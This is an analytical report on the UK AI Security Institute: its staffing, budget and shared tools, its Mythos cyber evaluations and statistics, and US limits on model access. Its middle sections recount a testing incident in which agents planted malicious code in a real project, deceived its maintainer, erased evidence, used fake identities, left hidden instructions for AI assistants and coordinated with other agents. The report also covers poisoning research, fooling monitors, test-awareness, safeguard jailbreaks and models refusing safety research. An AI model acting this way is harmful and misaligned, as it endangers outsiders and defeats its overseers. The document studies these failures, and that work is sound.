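A public body can acquire tacit knowledge most quickly by hiring people who have it. AISI's *Blog* records that between October 2023 and February 2024 the institute recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and took on 23 researchers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

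Irving's move is the best-documented case. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that he thought safety research was progressing too slowly and that senior researchers were scarcest in work close to policy. He was also uneasy that safety work inside a company speeds up AI development as a whole. While deciding, he asked what he would do at the institute if others were already handling evaluations. When asked for his own ideas, he filled a whiteboard with topics. He went on to develop the institute's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, so AISI gained a line of research as well as an experienced researcher.

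CEPA's article credits the institute's recruits from DeepMind and other labs with helping to build trust with companies. This is plausible, since engineers share findings more readily with people who understand them. But the article's author was a Google Public Policy Fellow, and the article offers no evidence from the companies.

The institute has developed some of its expertise itself. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard and was 25 when The New York Times profiled the institute in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The article described a staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, many of whom had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty" in government.

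AISI pays its staff, other than senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year. An AISI advertisement on the job site Jobijoba splits this into a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". According to the advertisement, the role is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists. Another government copying AISI would probably have to make a similar exception. Even then, it could not match a developer's offer, so it would depend on people who want to do public work for a few years.

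Experts who join a public body for a tour of duty eventually leave. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute in autumn 2025. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit research organisation there while continuing to advise AISI. AISI's *Careers* page now lists him and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff. Others may leave for a developer. The institute has survived these departures, but an organisation of its size loses a lot of experience when a few senior researchers leave.

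Secondments, in which one employer lends staff to another, would cost a government less than permanent hiring. Little public information exists about them. AISI's careers page mentions people on secondment but doesn't say how many there are or which employers lend them. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to make transfers of expert staff possible. A developer's employee on loan to a safety institute might have to test the employer's next model or a rival's, which would be a conflict of interest. Sending evaluators into the company avoids some of this difficulty. If governments could fill some of the places that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embedded evaluators, government staff would see how a developer tests a model day to day, as few outsiders have.

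### Joint research and shared software

Joint research lets public researchers work on questions they could not easily study alone. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave later. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, called it the largest study of its kind to date. The researchers concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. Studying them requires following planted data through a model's training, which developers do routinely but governments rarely do.

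AISI also worked with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a paper about monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Isaac and Larter said Google DeepMind's 2025 research agreement with AISI builds partly on that work. Under the agreement, the company plans to study the economy partly by simulating real work tasks and having experts score them. A topic enters a programme like this only if both sides want to study it, so a public body that did only joint research would tend to neglect questions a developer found unwelcome.

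Irving's experience suggests that the problem is manageable. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company, a view he later called "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest there, such as research that needs training at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he came to think that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. His judgement is informed, though he was about to found an independent research organisation, which gave him some reason to value independence.

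AISI, for example, developed its skill in AI control before any developer had control defences it could ask to access. Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried to misbehave. AISI's researchers built simulated defences and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor their models' activity, and by July 2026 AISI was testing the internal monitors of frontier developers.

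Software lets people use the expertise of others they have never met. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing language models. It handles the mechanical parts of an evaluation, such as sending prompts, letting a model use tools, running conversations over several turns and having another model grade the answers. AISI later added ready-made evaluations, a kit for isolating agents from other computer systems, and tools for searching transcripts. In June 2026 it published parts of the engineering set-up it uses for its own tests. Beaumont wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, but he did not give a number of users.

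With Inspect, a small institute can avoid months of programming and produce results that others can repeat. Its staff must still choose the token budget and check whether a model is refusing, although newer tools make refusals easier to spot. AISI also keeps some of its tests private, including the hacking exercises in its transcript study. This is sensible because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little. A government that downloads Inspect therefore has to write its own difficult questions or persuade AISI to share some.

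### Briefings and feedback on safeguards

A technical briefing can change policy quickly. Rishi Sunak recalled to The New York Times that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him in 2023 that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". He announced the UK's AI Safety Institute later that year. But officials without technical staff have little means of checking what a company chooses to tell them.

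It is not entirely clear how much developers now tell AISI. On its *About* page, AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. Both may be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold the details. Training details matter for AISI's research. Its study of cheating found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggested that training techniques largely shaped the behaviour. To find out which techniques, AISI would need information that developers do not normally give it.

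The institute also has to share its knowledge with the rest of government. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that a training course developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants. In his first few days, Irving advised on the wording of the Seoul commitments to get the technical details right. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. This last route may be the most important, because Ofcom can enforce online safety law.

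The closest working contact between developers and public bodies is the exchange over safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025, which has continued since. In 2026 Davies's team broke through the protections on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. The company's replies to such findings show the testers which weaknesses it can repair and which return in another form, as a single round of testing would not.

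AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, according to The New York Times. Confidentiality affects even fairly harmless findings. In its transcript study, AISI called the two developers A and B and numbered the models, although all nine were already public. Another country's institute can learn from the study to check for refusals, but it can't tell which model refused 30% of the time, so it doesn't know which of its own past results to distrust.

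### AISI's resources beside a developer's

AISI counts more than 100 technical staff, while The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026. AISI's annual budget is £66 million, while CAISI receives about $10 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* (2026) reports that the UK government granted AISI £240 million in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million that October.

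AISI also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing AISI uses. In a policy paper on computing, the UK government promised the institute dedicated access. This is useful because the research on token budgets found that the most informative tests can require a lot of computing.

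The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That is about as much every two days as AISI's annual budget of about $88 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving its customers. Anthropic has not disclosed what it spends on safety research, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety received 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. If even 1% of Anthropic's total computing bill went to safety, that would be twice AISI's budget for the same six months.

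AISI cannot repeat a developer's testing in full with these resources. It can examine a few risks closely, and it does better where it has something the developer lacks. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, judged that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but criticised its reliance on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

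### What governments know that developers do not

Some knowledge flows from governments to companies. States have spent decades studying how hostile groups try to make weapons and break into computer networks, and they keep much of what they know secret. CEPA's article gives this as a reason safety institutes can play an important role in testing. A developer can hire biologists to judge whether a model's answer is correct, but the biologists may not know which steps have held up real weapons programmes. An expert with access to intelligence can concentrate on those steps. The developer can then learn that an answer is dangerous without learning the secret reason, although it has to take the expert's word.

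Beaumont's appointment from GCHQ probably strengthened this side of the institute. Narayan told the parliamentary committee that the new leadership's experience of national security assessments was "a very important function to have inside government". Combining the two kinds of expertise in one person is harder. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but according to its careers page, Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the higher level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from San Francisco may understand the model very well but have to wait years to see the most secret intelligence about how someone might misuse it, so the institute relies on mixed teams.

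Companies also adopt methods that public bodies developed. Inspect is the clearest case, since a developer that adopts it uses a government's software to run its tests. AISI has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Vulnerability disclosure is an established practice in which outsiders report a security flaw privately so that the owner can fix it before attackers learn of it. In October 2026 AISI set out its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and how it would work with companies to develop them. Through such work, a government without a frontier model can influence what developers do, as long as they find its advice useful.

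### What remains when a partnership ends

If a developer ended its partnership with AISI, the institute would keep its staff, its software, its private tests and the checking habits it has learned from thousands of transcripts. Its knowledge of the developer's models would soon be out of date. AISI estimated in earlier work that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of nearly sixfold growth per year. Its knowledge of the developer's safeguards may stay current for longer, until the developer redesigns them.

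The skills would fade more slowly, particularly if the institute could keep practising. It could test the developer's models after release, as any customer can, and study models whose weights are free to download. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all its privileged access could therefore still study, with full access to the weights, models about half a year behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It would be less able to judge the newest models before release, and it would lose the developer's replies to its findings.

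Other forms of help build less lasting expertise. The Treasury's October 2026 package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, a new body separate from AISI that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab's scientists will no doubt learn a great deal from using the models, but the credits pay only for the use of a company's product. If the companies stopped providing credits, a lab that had built its methods around the models would have to pay for access itself or rebuild its methods.

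## Have public evaluators found things the developers had not?

By 2026 AISI had the staff, software and access to test frontier models in some depth, but this did not guarantee that it could tell developers anything they did not already know. The best evidence on whether it could comes from its work on Anthropic's Mythos models between April and October 2026.

AISI's earlier public findings were mostly about trends. The Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of models from several companies. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Its testers had also found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, though this was getting harder. For biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released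 six months later. No single developer could have made this comparison, because each sees only its own unreleased models, but each probably had a fair idea of how its own model performed.

In June 2026 AISI made early progress towards getting past the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5. This progress fits the earlier pattern, although it falls short of a working method.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

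Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, on 7 April 2026. The company gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI tested the model in two ways and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

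In one set of tests, AISI gave models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these. AISI gave each model about five runs with up to 50 million tokens, but it did not state how many expert-level exercises there were, so readers cannot calculate how precise the 73% is.

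The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. On a range called "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of that range, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

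AISI's ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access to them, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit might have produced more successes.

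### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the model's three successes give only a rough estimate of its true success rate on this range. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If the true rate were 65%, three or fewer successes would be equally rare.

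For some purposes this uncertainty hardly matters. One success proves that the model can carry out the entire attack, and a criminal who fails can try again. Even at a success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success.

The small number of attempts matters more for comparisons between models. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 in none of its ten. If the two models were equally capable, all three successes would still fall to Mythos Preview about one time in ten, which is not rare enough to rule out luck. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, because each attempt is scored out of 32 rather than as a pass or fail.

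The interval also describes only how often Mythos Preview would complete this particular simulated network, whereas a minister would want to know about networks in general. All ten attempts face the same flaws and layout, and any mistakes AISI made when building the network. If the model happens to be good at exploiting one of those flaws, that advantage applies to all ten attempts. Repeated runs of one task are therefore weaker evidence about networks in general than the same number of runs on different tasks.

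Repeated runs of one task provide weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (identical). With ten runs of one task and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the ten runs provide about as much evidence as single attempts at two different networks. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody can estimate the real one from a single network.

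AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The interval for six successes in ten is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier interval. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing evidence of improvement, because The Decoder reported that no model had completed that range before.

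### How governments used the result

British ministers acted on the April evaluation within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They added that AISI now thought the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The new rate gives eightfold growth in a year, up from a little under threefold.

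Ministers could rely on their own public body for these claims, and they presented its work as an independently verified assessment. They left out AISI's warning that the ranges were easier than real networks. The omission probably did little harm, because the advice that followed was modest. The letter asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain the government's basic security certificate and follow guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's result made this advice more urgent, but Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the government recommended the same measures against traditional threats.

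It is harder to show that other governments relied on AISI. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly urged organisations to get the basics of security right. In June the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Kumari attributes to national security concerns. Both actions fit with what AISI had found, but neither is evidence that a foreign government accepted AISI's judgement instead of forming its own.

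Anthropic also learned little from the evaluation. It had restricted Mythos Preview at launch because of the abilities that AISI later measured. Customers and ministers still had good reason to want AISI's second opinion, because AISI did not sell the model and had given the same test to competing models.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI made its most original finding while testing for something else. In July 2026, it used seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had open internet access and no cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

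Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reconstructs that agent's activity from AISI's technical report. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name matched a keyword in it. That led to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer was connected with AISI, but the agent planned to put malicious code into software that one of them maintained, wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network, and take control from there.

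The plan could not have worked, but the agent pursued it for 34 hours. It submitted the malicious code to the project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software, and hid it behind a real bug fix. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. It used a second invented identity to vouch for the code, then thanked that identity for its independent check. It also sent files to the maintainers under false names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the discussion, but the maintainer refused the code.

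The person who gave the warning had found one of the agent's files suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly controlled that environment and searched it for passwords but obtained nothing. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that the margin between success and failure had been narrow in several cases, and that human vigilance had decided the outcome where no technical barrier would have.

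In another run, a Mythos 5 agent placed a malicious installer in 145 GitHub repositories it was using and deliberately published a password-like token for its account. Agents in three other runs, including a GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found and used the token. The Mythos 5 agent then left them written instructions for sharing the account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent also used public services to connect its attack tools to the internet.

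AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It had told the agents to solve the exercise but had never told them to deceive anyone.

### AISI's own part in it

The agents could reach real people only because AISI had given them internet access. This was common practice in frontier evaluations, since agents need to download tools, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. AISI admitted in its report that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed their training made such an instruction unnecessary.

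The exercise also contained a mistake. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task. A task that seems impossible may well push a model to break rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to succeed, so the mistake does not explain the whole incident.

Some of the failures were avoidable. According to The Hacker News, a project to limit which websites agents could reach had been on AISI's list since April, but AISI prioritized building harder ranges. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* pointed out that AISI's agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. A cautious evaluator might have responded to that disclosure by checking its own tests that week.

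AISI reacted well once it noticed the problem. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. A week later AISI published an account of the incident and a technical report, which Obsolete compared favourably with OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI did stop it within an hour of the alarm, but had failed to notice it for the previous three days.

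Narayan also called the models' actions deliberate, a stronger claim than AISI had made. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. The agent had rejected one attack because it considered real-world harm unacceptable, and it had concluded that GitHub was probably real shortly before it submitted the malicious code. At other times it treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

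AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with help from the NCSC. It could then resume most of its work. Staff had also scanned roughly 40,000 past samples.

### The investigation with Anthropic

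Both developers initially stressed that the tests were unlike ordinary use. Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, and that it looked forward to learning more with AISI (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told TRT Haber that the company would keep working with partners on stronger evaluation standards (*Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*).

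An important weakness of AISI's August analysis was that it relied on summaries of the models' reasoning. At one point the summary was missing because, Obsolete reports, the model that wrote the summaries had apparently refused to summarise a passage about deceiving the maintainers. For its next study, AISI had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, including OpenAI's, so it could examine why a model had acted as it did.

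Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published the results on 23 October 2026 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long tasks produce more text than a model can hold at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, or asked it whether the attack would do harm.

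With about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But even with 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample where the researchers let it continue. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A model's answers to direct questions are therefore a poor guide to what it will do midway through a long task.

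Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in any other model they tested.

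Other models behaved as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Two of the six were OpenAI's. The researchers left an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these comparisons because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They also built a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, in which other models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack. Neither OpenAI nor the developer of Mythos 5 is well placed to make such a comparison, since each would need full access to the other's models.

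The work was stronger partly because AISI and Anthropic collaborated. They shared their findings and agreed on which staff could read the full transcripts, and each published its own analysis. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. Its researchers also replayed the task from a point in the transcript where the agent was already close to attacking. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The rate from the beginning of a task should be much lower than 83%, because the replays started so close to the attack.

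On the day of publication, AISI named the model and reported that it was the worst of those tested for invalid justifications. This is good evidence that AISI can publish findings unfavourable to a developer, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is not quite conclusive, because Anthropic cooperated and had already disclosed similar incidents of its own, so the publication did not test what would happen if a company objected.

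Nobody outside the two organisations has yet publicly checked their account. AISI had planned since August to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, review the incident, and in October it was giving METR the transcripts. That review has apparently not appeared. METR did publish a report on Anthropic in November, but it covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, as The Indian Express explains in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate four incidents in the company's own tests.

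### How often did the models misbehave?

The count of 17 actions to two is not a sound basis for comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, because one persistent agent can add many actions to the total and, as The Hacker News noted, AISI had not established that the two models ran under matching conditions. The number of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is a fairer measure. AISI did 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 runs for the other five models. None of those 44 included an unsanctioned action.

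| Result | Runs | Observed rate | 95% interval if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview completes it, May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned action, July | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol takes unsanctioned action, July | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Other five models take unsanctioned action, July | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

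The last row needs a slightly different calculation, because a rate cannot fall below zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no event in 44 independent runs would be (1 − p)⁴⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. Dividing three by the number of runs, known as the "rule of three", gives a quick approximation of that 7%. A model that attacked strangers once in every 15 runs on average would therefore be unlikely to show no attacks in 44 runs, but one that did so once in every 30 would still have more than a one-in-five chance.

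The evidence for any one of the five models is weaker still. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and seeing no events in nine runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. So a government choosing between models could not treat any of the five as safe in this respect.

All these intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. They used only two ranges, and some shared the same faulty instructions. If the 44 clean runs were split equally between the ranges, and the correlation between runs on the same range was 0.2, they would provide about as much information as eight independent runs. The upper limit would then rise from 7% to about 30%. The runs with misbehaviour affected one another more directly, because agents found a token that another agent had published. GPT-5.6 Sol's only run with misbehaviour was one of these, so part of what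 it did depended on an earlier run by Mythos 5.

AISI's earlier alignment tests show why a clean result can be hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models, one of them then unreleased, often refused to help with the research. Those tests covered older models and a different kind of misconduct, so the July incident does not contradict them. But AISI came across serious deception while testing hacking skill, not in the tests it had designed to look for misbehaviour.

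### Did the findings change anything?

AISI found something new in July, although Anthropic was discovering related problems at the same time. On 30 July, two days after AISI's alarm, Anthropic disclosed that it had found three cases in its own records in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. In one case, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later found a fourth case and searched about 481 million transcripts for others, but found nothing of similar severity.

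In 43 runs, AISI found behaviour that was absent from the four cases Anthropic had found itself. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of those cases that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, since AISI had given its agents open internet access and most of the company's 481 million transcripts showed no sign of such access. Anthropic also admitted that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

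The evidence that developers make changes because of AISI is strongest for safeguards. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic fixed specific weaknesses that AISI had reported. Changes made after July 2026 are harder to trace to AISI. On 31 August, Anthropic announced improvements to its monitoring and alignment work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which named both its own incidents and AISI's. It later added pre-release tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The exercise closely resembles the mistake in AISI's instructions, but the September assessment that described the new tests expressly excluded AISI's incident. AISI was probably one of several causes of the later changes.

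The models may also have improved less than their scores suggest. In Anthropic's replication of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company thinks changes in training caused the drop. But Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack at all in their replays, did better partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment. The scores don't show whether a model would behave as well if it did not suspect a test.

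AISI and Anthropic also differ somewhat on whether Anthropic would have noticed the behaviour without outside help. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged it immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI warned that a model's false reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, and cited Anthropic's own finding that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident. Both can be right, because in Anthropic's tests the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, while the monitor that reviewed the reasoning afterwards did not. AISI's warning is useful to any company that relies mainly on reviewing a model's reasoning afterwards.

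None of these cases shows that an AISI finding delayed or stopped a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and the US government forced the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 in June, before AISI's incident. AISI has no power to order a delay. A developer might have privately postponed a release after hearing from AISI, and outsiders might not know.

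## What happens when a developer or its home government withholds a model?

AISI could test the Mythos models only as long as Anthropic shared them and the US government allowed it. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but AISI missed at least one major model in the meantime.

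### The June export ban

A US executive order of 2 June asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for government testing for 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, points out that the order gave the US government access to models before any other partner, and that a classified threshold determined which models the order covered. A foreign institute therefore could not know which models were likely to reach it late.

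Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards so that the company can sell it to anyone. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on the company's staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying.

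Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, is the main source for the government's reasons. Lutnick's letter cited national security without giving details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of the method, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's evidence.

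AISI, the US government and private organisations had already tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the ban covered any foreign national, which on its face included AISI's British staff. When peers raised the matter four days later, a government minister said that AISI had tested both models before release and that Britain was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether AISI could still use the models, and she declined to discuss American decisions on export controls (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

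On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations, all American. Lutnick lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By late July AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own cyber tests, so it had regained any access it lost in June.

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to one anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release to a small group. By August, two anonymous sources had told CNBC that the administration decided which organisations could join both companies' early-access programmes, although the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

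### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. As before, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). At launch these organisations were all American. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

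The Financial Times soon reported, citing unnamed British officials, that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Some officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, notes that nobody had confirmed this suspicion. It also mentions that in August, before Mythos 5.1 came out, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, was reported to have ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

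AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 soon became public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had been pressing AISI for a meeting, and complained in a letter of 7 September that the institute had left the committee's request unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to the committee that month that the institute did not have the model. According to the Indian Express, he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to it.

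De Zoete also wrote that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models before release, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, he credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers for this. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at almost the same time as Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, so whatever the reason for Anthropic's decision, there was no general ban on sharing American models with Britain in early September.

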